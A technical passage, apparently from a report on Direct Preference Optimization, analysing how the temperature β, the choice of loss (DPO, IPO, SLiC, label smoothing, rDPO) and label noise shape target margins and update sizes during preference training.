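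Descriptions of the method often confuse the implicit reward's ranking of two responses with the policy's own ranking. Rafailov and colleagues correctly say that the weight reflects how wrongly the implicit reward orders the responses, but it is easy to read "implicit reward" as "model". Roitman writes that the weight is largest when the model currently prefers the wrong answer, but his own numerical example is a counterexample. The prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old, and the chosen response compares it to two magic coins. The policy gives that response a log-probability of −15.3, up from −16.1 under the reference model, and gives a textbook definition −12.8, down from −12.5. With β = 0.1 the score is 0.11, and Roitman comments that the model barely prefers the chosen response. In fact the policy has only moved slightly towards the chosen response, and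 still makes the textbook definition about twelve times as probable.

The same mistake is easy to make when reading training logs. The accuracy reported by Hugging Face's software is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, meaning Δ is above zero. Midway through training, the pair in the worked example already counts as correct, but the policy does not give the chosen response the higher probability until Δ exceeds 5.

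Wills and colleagues formally name this quantity contextual preference accuracy and show that the logistic loss controls it. If the average loss is within ε of the lowest value any predictor could achieve, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of its best value. The bound is quite loose. Guaranteeing an accuracy within ten percentage points of the best requires a loss within 0.005 of the minimum, when the loss is only 0.693 at the start of training. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment also showed that near-perfect accuracy in this sense need not improve the outputs.

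### Training without the weight

A simpler method raises the log-likelihood of every chosen response and lowers that of every rejected response, without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried this in 2023 and called it the unlikelihood baseline. They used it in their film-review sentiment experiments but dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue experiments, where its outputs were generally meaningless. Their appendix shows two of its summaries of Reddit posts. One begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" until the sample ends. The other mentions an old woman tripping, then also repeats "when" to the end.

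A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit, so the unweighted objective can always improve by making the rejected response less likely. Rejected responses are mostly ordinary English, so continually lowering their probability eventually damages the model's use of the grammar and vocabulary they share with good responses. The weight shrinks the gradient as the margin grows. At βΔ = 5, the weight is 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of its starting value.

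The evidence is thin, since it consists of two printed samples and the researchers' description of the rest. Dropping the weight also removes the gradient's dependence on the reference model, because it amounts to replacing −log σ(βΔ) with −βΔ. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of a weight that shrinks as the margin grows from the value of measuring progress against a fixed model, since DPO combines the two.

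### Other losses on the same score

The logistic function is one choice among many. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as binary classification, where the real target is the number of misclassified pairs. That count jumps from one to zero as the score crosses zero, which makes it useless for gradient descent, so statisticians replace it with a smoother function g. The general loss is the average of

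g(βΔ)

over the dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the same form to compare three methods: DPO, IPO, which is Azar and colleagues' squared-error variant, and SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration. The weight on a pair is now −g′(βΔ), the downward slope of the loss at the current score. The table gives it for the three stages of the worked pair and for a much larger margin of 20.

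| Loss | g(z) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 7 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear (no weight) | −z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learning rate can partly compensate for the rows' differences in overall size, so the pattern along each row matters more. Hinge loss has a constant gradient until βΔ reaches 1, here at a margin of 10, and zero gradient after that. Squared loss is lowest at the same margin, and training on it reduces larger margins. The gradient of logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

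This last property is a well-known nuisance in ordinary logistic regression. If some line separates the passes from the failures perfectly, the fitted slope grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better. Preference datasets often contain each pair once, with one label, and a large network can usually separate them all. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that DPO's margins keep growing during training, roughly with the logarithm of training time, while IPO's settle at a fixed value. In the paper's experiment, DPO's final margin was 1,041 with clean labels, 114 with 5% of the labels flipped, and 64 with 20% flipped. Contradictory labels stop the growth because a large margin produces a very large loss on every pair whose label is wrong.

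Any g that slopes downwards at zero is a candidate, because the first step then goes in the right direction. Tang and colleagues take several more from the classification literature, including the exponential loss e⁻ᶻ and the Savage loss 1/(1 + eᶻ)². They list the Savage loss as convex, but it isn't, because it levels off at 1 for very negative scores. At a score of −5 the logistic weight is 0.99 and the Savage weight is 0.01, so the Savage loss gives almost no weight to a pair that looks badly wrong. This may be useful if the label is probably a mistake. *DPO Unchained* (2025), which rebuilds DPO from the theory of human choice, argues that the loss doesn't need to be convex anyway.

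The choice of g may matter less than the range of options suggests. Tang and colleagues found in experiments that the variants reached similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference model, although the best β varied among them.

### Which tokens count, and whether to average them

All of this assumes that the software computes each log-likelihood as the derivation requires, by summing the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Two details of the code can change the score without causing an error message.

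The network reads the prompt and the response as one sequence and produces a probability for every token, so the code needs a mask that keeps only the response tokens. If the code sums the log-likelihoods, forgetting the mask changes neither Δ nor the gradient. Both sequences in a pair begin with the same prompt, and the model gives its tokens the same log-likelihoods in each, so the prompt's contribution cancels. Roitman is therefore mistaken, for sums, to warn that forgetting the mask makes the model optimise the likelihood of the prompt and gives the wrong effective β. If the code averages the log-likelihoods, forgetting the mask does distort Δ, because the prompt's tokens enlarge both divisors.

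The second detail is that some developers average each response's log-likelihood ratio over its tokens. Suppose the chosen response in the worked pair has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 40. At the later stage, the chosen response has gained 1 and the rejected response has lost 6, so the averaged margin is 1/50 + 6/40, or 0.17, instead of 7. If the mask failed to exclude a 100-token prompt whose likelihood had not changed, the averaged margin would be 1/150 + 6/140, or about 0.05.

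A margin of 0.17 with β = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.685, barely below the starting value, so averaging needs a much larger β. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained with averaged ratios and β = 5, which is fifty times the default of 0.1 used by Rafailov and colleagues. But when both responses have T tokens, averaging with β = 5 gives exactly the same loss as summing with β = 5/T, which is 0.1 for 50 tokens and 0.01 for 500. Khorasani and colleagues use separate symbols for the two kinds of β and caution that setting them to the same number does not make the KL penalty equally strong. Any published value of β is hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages.

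The argument for averaging token log-likelihoods is that sums mix length with quality. Suppose training raises the log-likelihood of every token by 0.02. A chosen response of 200 tokens gains 4 and a rejected response of 100 tokens gains 2, so Δ rises from 0 to 2 although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. With averages, Δ stays at 0. But the derivation in the previous section produces a sum, and dividing by length breaks the link to the KL-penalised objective that DPO was designed to optimise. *DPO Unchained* accommodates length normalisation within its own, more general theory, so averaging does have some theoretical basis.

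Experiments haven't settled whether summing or averaging over tokens is better. Khorasani and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with an averaged version, training Llama 3.1 8B on human preference data. A separate reward model scored the averaged version's responses higher in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another, and the responses were shorter on average. But this version also used the fitted prompt scale and required larger margins for stronger preferences, so averaging may explain only part of the improvement. Roitman reports that averaging reduces the tendency to raise scores through length but can hurt instruction-following, and that summing remains more common in production. Hugging Face's software offers both and sums by default.

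## What the temperature fixes at the optimum

With log-likelihoods summed over tokens, β has an exact meaning if several raters have judged each pair and training has reached the minimum of the loss. It then sets how far apart the likelihoods of the two responses end up. Most preference datasets don't have several raters per pair, and where every pair has only one label, the minimum may not depend on β at all.

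### The target margin

Suppose that a share α of raters prefer the response marked "chosen" and the rest prefer the other one. If the data record every vote, the pair's average loss is

−α log σ(βΔ) − (1 − α) log σ(−βΔ)

The derivative with respect to Δ is β[σ(βΔ) − α]. The loss therefore falls as Δ grows for as long as the predicted probability σ(βΔ) is below α, and it rises after that. At the minimum the two are equal, and inverting the sigmoid gives the target margin:

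Δ* = log(α / (1 − α)) / β

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states the same result in terms of odds. At the optimum, the policy's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one equal the reference model's odds multiplied by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). This assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data contain the true preference proportions.

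| Share preferring the chosen response | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7 | 84.7 | 8.47 | 1.69 |
| α = 0.9 | 219.7 | 22.0 | 4.39 |

These are differences in log-likelihood, so the odds change exponentially with them. With α = 0.7, training multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by about 4,800 at β = 0.1 and by 5.4 at β = 0.5. If the whole margin came from lowering the probability of a 100-token rejected response, the probability of each token would have to fall by an average of about 1.7% at β = 0.5, 8% at β = 0.1 and 57% at β = 0.01. A fall of 57% per token would mean the model was no longer close to its reference model.

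The target does not depend on response length or the reference model. The policy starts from the reference model, and Δ* determines how far it moves from there.

At β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds by the raters' odds. A policy that started with equal likelihoods for the two responses would then choose between them 70:30, as the raters do. The values of β in common use are far below 1, so the policy almost always gives the preferred response, even when only a mild majority of raters favour it. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises existing DPO methods for interpolating poorly between the reference model and measured human preferences. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that as β falls, the policy moves away from the reference model, reaches the raters' odds at β = 1, and then continues past them towards always giving the preferred response.

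### Temperature and inverse temperature

The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T). In the optimal policy, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), β takes the place of T. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls this parameter a temperature, though it uses the symbol τ. Raising β flattens the exponential and keeps the policy close to the reference model, while lowering it concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest reward.

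In σ(βΔ), the same β multiplies the margin Δ, so it acts as an inverse temperature, and raising it makes the curve steeper. A margin of 10 gives a predicted preference of 73% when β is 0.1 and 99.3% when β is 0.5.

The two descriptions are consistent. Dividing a difference in reward by β gives a difference in log-likelihood, so when β is large, a small movement of the policy represents a strong preference, and the policy reaches its target after moving only a little. "High temperature" is therefore a fair description of the policy if it means close to the reference model rather than close to random, but it is a misleading description of the sigmoid.

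The notation is also confusing, because physicists use β for 1/T. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) follows that convention and weights the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Its β = 10 is β = 0.1 in this report.

### A KL coefficient divided by rater noise

The derivation in the second section gave β one job, as the coefficient of the KL penalty. But it also assumed, without saying so, that raters' judgements have a noise of fixed size. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the two quantities separately. Let λ be the KL coefficient, and let s be the scale of the noise in the raters' comparisons, so that

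P(y_w preferred) = σ((r_w − r_l) / s)

For the optimal policy, the reward difference is λΔ. Substituting it gives σ(λΔ/s), which is the DPO formula with

β = λ / s

The usual derivation sets s = 1, and β and λ then coincide.

Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and a developer wants λ = 0.1. The optimal margin under the penalised objective is then 1/0.1 = 10, regardless of how noisy the raters are. With s = 1, 73% of raters choose the better response, and the optimal margin for DPO with β = 0.1 is also 10. If the raters are twice as noisy, only 62% choose the better response, and DPO's optimal margin with the same β falls to 5, as it would if the KL coefficient had doubled. The developer would have to lower β to 0.05 to restore the margin to 10.

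The developer can't determine s from the labels. A 62% majority could come from noisy raters and a reward difference of 1, or from precise raters and a difference of 0.5. Khorasani and colleagues described the same difficulty for preference data in general. In DPO, λ = 0.1 with s = 1 gives the same loss as λ = 0.2 with s = 2 for every pair and every policy. Trying many values of β does not help, as Kruzhilov points out, because it varies the ratio λ/s without showing whether λ or s has changed.

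β only loosely controls how far the model may move from the reference model. It does not bound the measured KL divergence, and in real runs a larger β does not always keep the model closer to the reference. The target margin depends on α, a property of the raters, as well as on β.

### One label per pair

The target margin Δ* is finite only if α is strictly between zero and one. According to Chen, Malladi and colleagues, the vast majority of preference datasets in 2024 either had a single rater or published only aggregated preferences. A pair with one label has a recorded α of 1, so the odds α/(1 − α) and the target margin are both infinite, whatever the value of β. The loss −log σ(βΔ) then has no minimum and keeps falling toward zero as Δ increases, though it approaches zero faster with a larger β.

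Azar and colleagues made this a central objection to DPO. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability whatever the KL coefficient. The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. If y and y′ are the only possible responses and start out equally likely, dropping y′ altogether gives a KL divergence of only 0.69, which cannot offset an infinite difference in reward when multiplied by any finite coefficient.

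The penalty's effect also weakens gradually as raters approach unanimity. At β = 0.1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 8.47 to the target margin. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9957 adds the same amount, even though that change is only about half a percentage point and too small to detect in most datasets.

Real unanimity is probably rare, but small samples often produce it. Azar and colleagues take a pair on which 80% of people would prefer y. The correct target for the margin at β = 0.1 is 13.9. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y, which makes the estimated share 1. With ten labels the chance is still 11%. With one label the estimate is always 0 or 1, so the margin is sent towards plus infinity four times in five and towards minus infinity one time in five. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that everyone shares with a preference that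 one person has reported. The loss is the same in both cases, but an infinite ratio is the right answer only when everyone shares the preference. When one person has reported it, the remedy is a better estimate of α, for instance from more raters.

Azar and colleagues also checked the argument by training a toy policy with three possible responses and one free parameter for each. The data contained each pair once, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always answering A at every value of β they tried. They also report the opposite problem, in which DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it has never won a comparison. They consider this less disruptive but much more common in real data, because when there are many possible responses and the dataset is small, some responses appear rarely or only once and may never win.

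### Separable data

A language model can't set the probability of each response independently, so the pairs in a real dataset constrain one another. Suppose a thousand similar pairs have one label each, and 200 of those labels go against the usual direction. If the network can't distinguish those 200 pairs from the rest, it has to give all thousand roughly the same margin. The best such margin is the target for α = 0.8, because 80% of the labels go in the usual direction. β stops determining the optimal margin only when the network can satisfy every label at once.

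In logistic regression, such data are called separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that no finite coefficients then minimise the loss. They write each row as a vector x so that a correct prediction means w · x > 0, where w is the vector of coefficients. Because the data are separable, some w₀ satisfies w₀ · x > 0 for every row. The gradient of the loss is a sum over the rows of x multiplied by a negative number, so its dot product with w₀ is a sum of negative terms. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite w. Gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the coefficients, and every row's score, w · x, tends to infinity.

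For the simple policies described earlier, whose margin is linear in the weights, DPO is exactly this regression. The proof does not apply as it stands to a full language model, but the very large margins reported in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* suggest that the conclusion still holds in practice.

The two-stage method should in theory have the same problem, since its reward model minimises the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the learned rewards finite. If the rewards of two responses never differ by more than 3, the KL-penalised optimum with a coefficient of 0.1 has a margin of at most 30. DPO lacks this incidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

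### IPO and label smoothing

One remedy is to change the loss so that it has a minimum even for a single label. Azar and colleagues' squared-error variant, IPO (identity preference optimisation), has the loss

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. (Tang and colleagues' version, used in the table of losses in the previous section, has its minimum at 1/β. It is the same loss with β counted differently.) If raters disagree, some labels pull the margin towards 1/(2β) and others towards −1/(2β), and the average loss is lowest at

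Δ* = (2α − 1) / (2β)

No value of α can take this beyond 1/(2β). Calandriello and colleagues also find that the squared loss keeps the policy's log-ratios near the reference model's, whereas minimising DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not. If two responses start out equally likely and all raters prefer the same one, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both values.

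IPO reaches a finite target by giving up the link to the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a response drawn from the data, minus the KL penalty, so the result depends on which responses the data contain. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of sampling responses, there are preferences under which IPO fails to give the highest probability to a response that beats every other response head to head. They also prove that this can't happen when preferences strengthen steadily along a single ranking, which includes all Bradley–Terry preferences. A more common drawback is that, with one label per pair, IPO has the same target for a pair on which raters would all agree as for one on which they would be divided.

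Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss and pretends that every label has a small chance ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this version to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, and call it conservative DPO, or cDPO. For a single label it has the same form as the average loss at the start of this section, with 1 − ε in place of α. The target follows at once:

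Δ* = log((1 − ε) / ε) / β

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 22.0. β again affects the target, since doubling β halves it. But the target now also depends on ε, which somebody has to choose. Lowering ε to 0.01 with β unchanged raises the target to 46.0.

When raters disagree, smoothing moves the recorded share towards one half. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best prediction is then

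α̃ = α + ε − 2αε

and the target margin is log(α̃ / (1 − α̃)) / β. For α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, α̃ is 0.82 and the target falls from 22.0 to 15.2. Smoothing thus also shrinks targets that were already finite and correct.

Huang and colleagues object to using one ε for every pair, because a clear preference needs less smoothing than a doubtful one. Their method groups training pairs by the model's predicted preference, counts how often the labels in each group contradict the prediction, and uses that frequency as the group's ε. This adds almost no computation, since training already produces the predictions. On models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, they report results competitive with DPO. Under their formula for the optimum, however, a truly unanimous preference still has an infinite target, because the labels never contradict the prediction and ε is therefore zero. The same may happen if the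 model memorises its training labels, because its predictions then match the labels even where the labels are wrong.

### What wrong labels do

A low α can mean that people disagree or that some labels are mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, a figure that includes both incorrect and ambiguous preferences. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or hostile feedback among the causes. If 30% of people really do prefer the other response, α = 0.7 is correct and the policy should reflect it. If everyone agrees and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the target margin of 8.47 is too small.

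If each label has a probability ε of being flipped, independently of everything else, the recorded share becomes α + ε − 2αε, as under label smoothing. With enough labels, random flips therefore shrink every target without reversing any, if ε is below one half. For example, when a fifth of the labels are flipped, a 90% preference is recorded as 74%, and its target at β = 0.1 drops from 22.0 to 10.5.

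Pairs with only one label each are a harder case, because the loss on a flipped pair is lowest when the margin is infinite in the wrong direction. Suppose the model has learned the right order from similar pairs and reached a true margin of 20, with β = 0.1. A clean pair then has an error weight of 0.12. A flipped pair has a recorded margin of −20 and an error weight of 0.88, more than seven times as large. The weight is meant to direct training towards the model's mistakes, but a wrong label raises it in the same way as a mistake by the model.

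Label smoothing makes this imbalance worse. Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing subtracts ε from the weight of every pair. With ε = 0.1, the weights become 0.02 for the clean pair and 0.78 for the flipped pair, which is about 40 times as large. Smoothing does limit how far a flipped pair can move the model, since it gives that pair a finite target, but it limits correctly labelled pairs just as much.

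Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, changes the sign of the correction:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) + ε log σ(−βΔ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean labels. An unflipped label contributes one combination of the two logarithms, and a flipped label contributes the same combination with their roles exchanged. Weighting these contributions by 1 − ε and ε and adding the four resulting terms leaves only −log σ(βΔ). The method replaces the recorded share α with (α − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which undoes the shrinkage.

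The next table compares the targets for β = 0.1, with ε = 0.1 for the two methods that use it.

| Recorded share α | DPO | Label smoothing | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 2 | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4 | infinite |
| 1 (a single label) | infinite | 22.0 | 5 | none; loss has no lower limit |

In the last column, a recorded share of 0.9 implies true unanimity, because the assumed 10% of flips accounts for all the disagreement. For a single label, rDPO does worse than DPO. The rDPO weight is the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.125, so it never falls to zero and the loss goes to minus infinity as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the policy's weights and scores are bounded. Under those assumptions, and for policies with a linear margin, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels,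 which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Correcting for noise and restraining the margin are different aims, and a method can serve one at the expense of the other. An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues shows the effect. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average sentiment score of the outputs after 1,000 steps and the target margin that each loss implies for a recorded share of 0.6. The targets assume β = 0.1 for every loss and ε = 0.4 for label smoothing and rDPO. The paper may have used other settings, but the order of the targets is the same whenever all the losses share the same β.

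| Method | Implied target margin | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 10 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | infinite | 0.99 |

DPO trained on the clean labels also scored 0.99. The scores mostly rise with the targets, and the two methods that restrain the margin most did worst. At this flip rate the model moved too little, and label smoothing made it move even less. However, the task favours methods that move the model further, because more positive sentiment always counts as better, so overshooting does not lower the score. Training also covered only 1.6 passes through the data (1,000 steps of 16 pairs), which left little time to memorise flipped labels.

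On a dialogue dataset, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller. With Llama 2 7B and ε = 0.1, rDPO improved on the supervised model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51%, DPO by 46% and label smoothing by 39%. *ROPO* also finds that smoothing brings only marginal gains against noise. In ordinary logistic regression, Huang and colleagues found that smoothing did lower the loss on new data when there were few rows for each coefficient, but they could set ε from the true probability of each label, which nobody knows for real preference data.

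Lowering β is another possible response to noise. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) argues that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when the responses vary in quality, but finds that DPO remains weak against flipped pairs. The paper adds a second parameter, β′, which changes how much each pair counts in training. The target formula partly supports these claims. With many labels per pair, a smaller β can offset the shrinkage that flips cause, but not for every pair at once, because flips shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. With a single label per pair, a smaller β still leaves a flipped pair's target at minus infinity.

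### Early stopping and finite training

Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the minimum of the DPO loss, but in practice training stops before reaching it. A run lasts for a fixed number of steps and the error weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the margin is still finite when training ends. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting, but they regard it as an extra form of regularisation and prefer a loss whose minimum is already a sensible policy.

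The theory of separable data gives the reply some support. Soudry and colleagues show that under gradient descent the coefficients grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the loss falls much faster, as 1/t. Applied to DPO with a linear margin, their result implies that the pairs with the smallest margins have

Δ ≈ (log t) / β

late in training, give or take a roughly constant amount. Two things follow. β still matters at any finite time even though it no longer sets a limit, since halving it roughly doubles the margin. And the growth is slow compared with the length of training, though hardly negligible in size: at β = 0.1, ten times as many steps add about 23 to the margin, more than the entire target for a 90% preference. The result is for plain gradient descent on a linear model, so for a language model trained with an adaptive optimiser it is only a rough guide.

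Measurements suggest that released models are far from the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used a dataset in which several raters had judged each pair to calculate how often an ideally trained policy would give the preferred response the higher likelihood. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median over a range of β was 99%, while the actual model's figure was 42%. Those pairs were not necessarily in the model's training data, so part of the gap may reflect a failure to generalise rather than training that stopped early. Still, a theory that describes only the minimum leaves out much of what determines the trained model.

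Some theorists therefore no longer assume that training converges. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training with noisy labels and a finite number of steps, for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They describe how performance on new pairs declines as the noise rate rises, and how this decline depends on the data distribution and the number of samples.

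On balance, the objection is right about the loss but overstated as a prediction about short training runs. After one or two passes through a large, noisy dataset, the policy is still far from any infinite target, and the sentiment experiment shows that a modest finite target can do more harm than no finite target. The objection is stronger when developers make many passes over a small, clean dataset, because a large network can separate it completely.

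Early stopping is also an imprecise substitute for a target margin, because it stops training on every pair at the same time. By then, the margins on easy pairs may be far too large, while those on difficult pairs have barely changed. The final margins then depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, so a value of β that worked in one run may not suit a longer one.

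## How the temperature changes the size of each update

Papers disagree about whether a larger β strengthens or restrains updates. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a small β weakens the preference signal and a large one can make updates too aggressive. *TrueBrief* (2026) states the opposite, that lower values give aggressive updates and higher values give controlled ones. *GAW-PO* (2026) also describes larger values as constraining the policy more.

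Roitman first says that a large β requires a large margin, so the policy moves aggressively, but later in the same chapter his guide to choosing β labels 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative". The first explanation is wrong about the margin, because the target margin shrinks as β rises. Yet a large β can still produce large updates, as he explains in his list of common pitfalls: with a very small β, the model is free to move far but receives almost no signal to do so.

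Each account is partly right, because β affects both the size of the update from a pair at a given point in training and how soon those updates shrink.

### The force on a pair

In the gradient derived earlier, the factor βσ(−βΔ) scales the update from each pair. It is the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the margin Δ. The temperature β appears in it twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the sigmoid.

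| Margin Δ | Force at β = 0.1 | Force at β = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.497 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 5.0 |
| +10 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.12 |

With β = 0.5, the loss produces a large update for a pair whose margin has moved the wrong way, but very little once the margin reaches 10. With β = 0.1, updates are small throughout but shrink much more slowly as the margin grows. Between the first and last rows of the table, the update size falls 148-fold at β = 0.5 and less than threefold at β = 0.1. The two settings give equal updates at a margin of about 5.

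When the margin Δ is zero or negative, a larger β always gives a larger update. When Δ is positive, the update is largest at β ≈ 1.28/Δ, which is 0.128 for a margin of 10 and 0.0128 for a margin of 100. No single β therefore gives the largest update throughout training.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) describes the same pattern in SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-likelihoods over tokens and has no reference model. Raising β strengthens the gradient on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and weakens it on pairs that are already well separated, so β acts partly as a filter on the data. At a gap of 0.5 in average log-likelihood, the gradient has almost vanished for β = 10 but not for β = 5. The comparison with DPO is limited because SimPO's gap measures the policy's own ranking rather than its change since training began.

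Because β has two roles, changing it for one pair also differs from giving that pair more weight. He et al. assign each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3, using language models to judge how large and how certain the difference in quality is. They prove that no set of fixed weights on the loss can reproduce the effect. This is because a weight multiplies the force by the same number at every margin, while raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by 6.8 at one margin in the table and by 0.12 at another.

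Giving important pairs a higher β can conflict with the aim of letting clear errors of fact or safety shape the model more than differences of style. A pair with β = 0.3 starts with ten times the weight in the update of a pair with β = 0.03. Once both margins pass about 10, however, the pair with β = 0.3 has the smaller weight, even though it was marked as more important.

### How far training gets before the force runs out

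Kruzhilov uses the force to model how far a training run moves a pair. He assumes that updates become negligible once the force falls below a small number τ, the stopping tolerance. This number lumps together the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Training on the pair then stops when

βσ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) is 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), this means e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and the margin at which training stops is

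Δ_stop = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

Kruzhilov estimates a tolerance τ of about 0.0006 for one set of runs. The force on a pair starts at β/2 and falls as the margin grows. If β is at most 2τ, here about 0.0012, the force does not exceed the tolerance even at the first step, so the pair never moves. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

Just above the dead zone, the stopping margin rises steeply with β, reaching 424 at β = 0.002. It peaks where the derivative of Δ_stop with respect to β is zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this condition becomes log v = 1 + 1/v, whose solution is v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, here 0.00275, and the margin there is 0.278/τ, or about 464.

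Beyond the β at which the stopping margin peaks, raising β lowers the stopping margin. Updates start larger, but they shrink sooner as the margin grows, and this second effect outweighs the first. The stopping margin is 275 at β = 0.01, 51 at β = 0.1 and 13 at β = 0.5.

These figures describe a pair that always carries the same label. If raters disagree, the pair may first reach the finite target from the previous section and stop there. For a 90% majority at β = 0.1, that target is 22, well below 51.

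The tolerance also depends on the learning rate, because each step changes the margin in proportion to the learning rate times the force. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves τ, which doubles the peak stopping margin and moves it to half the β. At β = 0.1, halving τ from 0.0006 to 0.0003 raises the stopping margin only from 51 to 58. At β = 0.001, the same change takes the pair out of the dead zone and raises the stopping margin from zero to 847, so a β that has no useful effect at one learning rate may produce a very large margin at another.

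As τ approaches zero, the stopping margin grows without limit for every β. This agrees with the earlier result that the loss on a pair with a single label has no minimum.

### A sweep over β with plain gradient descent

Kruzhilov tested the model on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset with about 36,000 training pairs. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. A change in the size of the gradient therefore changes the size of the update in proportion. Every run made six passes through the data and used the same learning-rate schedule, with a maximum of 0.0002. Training changed only the 33 million parameters of the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model.

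At the start of training, every margin is zero and every force is β/2, so the gradient should be proportional to β. In measurements averaged over five repetitions, the initial gradient divided by β varied by only about 2% across a 20-fold range of β, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

The next table compares the formula with the results of a wider sweep. Each measured value comes from the epoch with the best validation score on Kruzhilov's ranking measure. The KL divergence is a per-token average.

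| β | Δ_stop for τ = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

A KL divergence of 0.83 per token means that the tokens the policy generates are typically 2.3 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. At β = 0.01 the divergence is 0.54 per token, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.7. For β of 0.0025 and above, the results fit the usual view that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Below 0.0025, the divergence increases with β.

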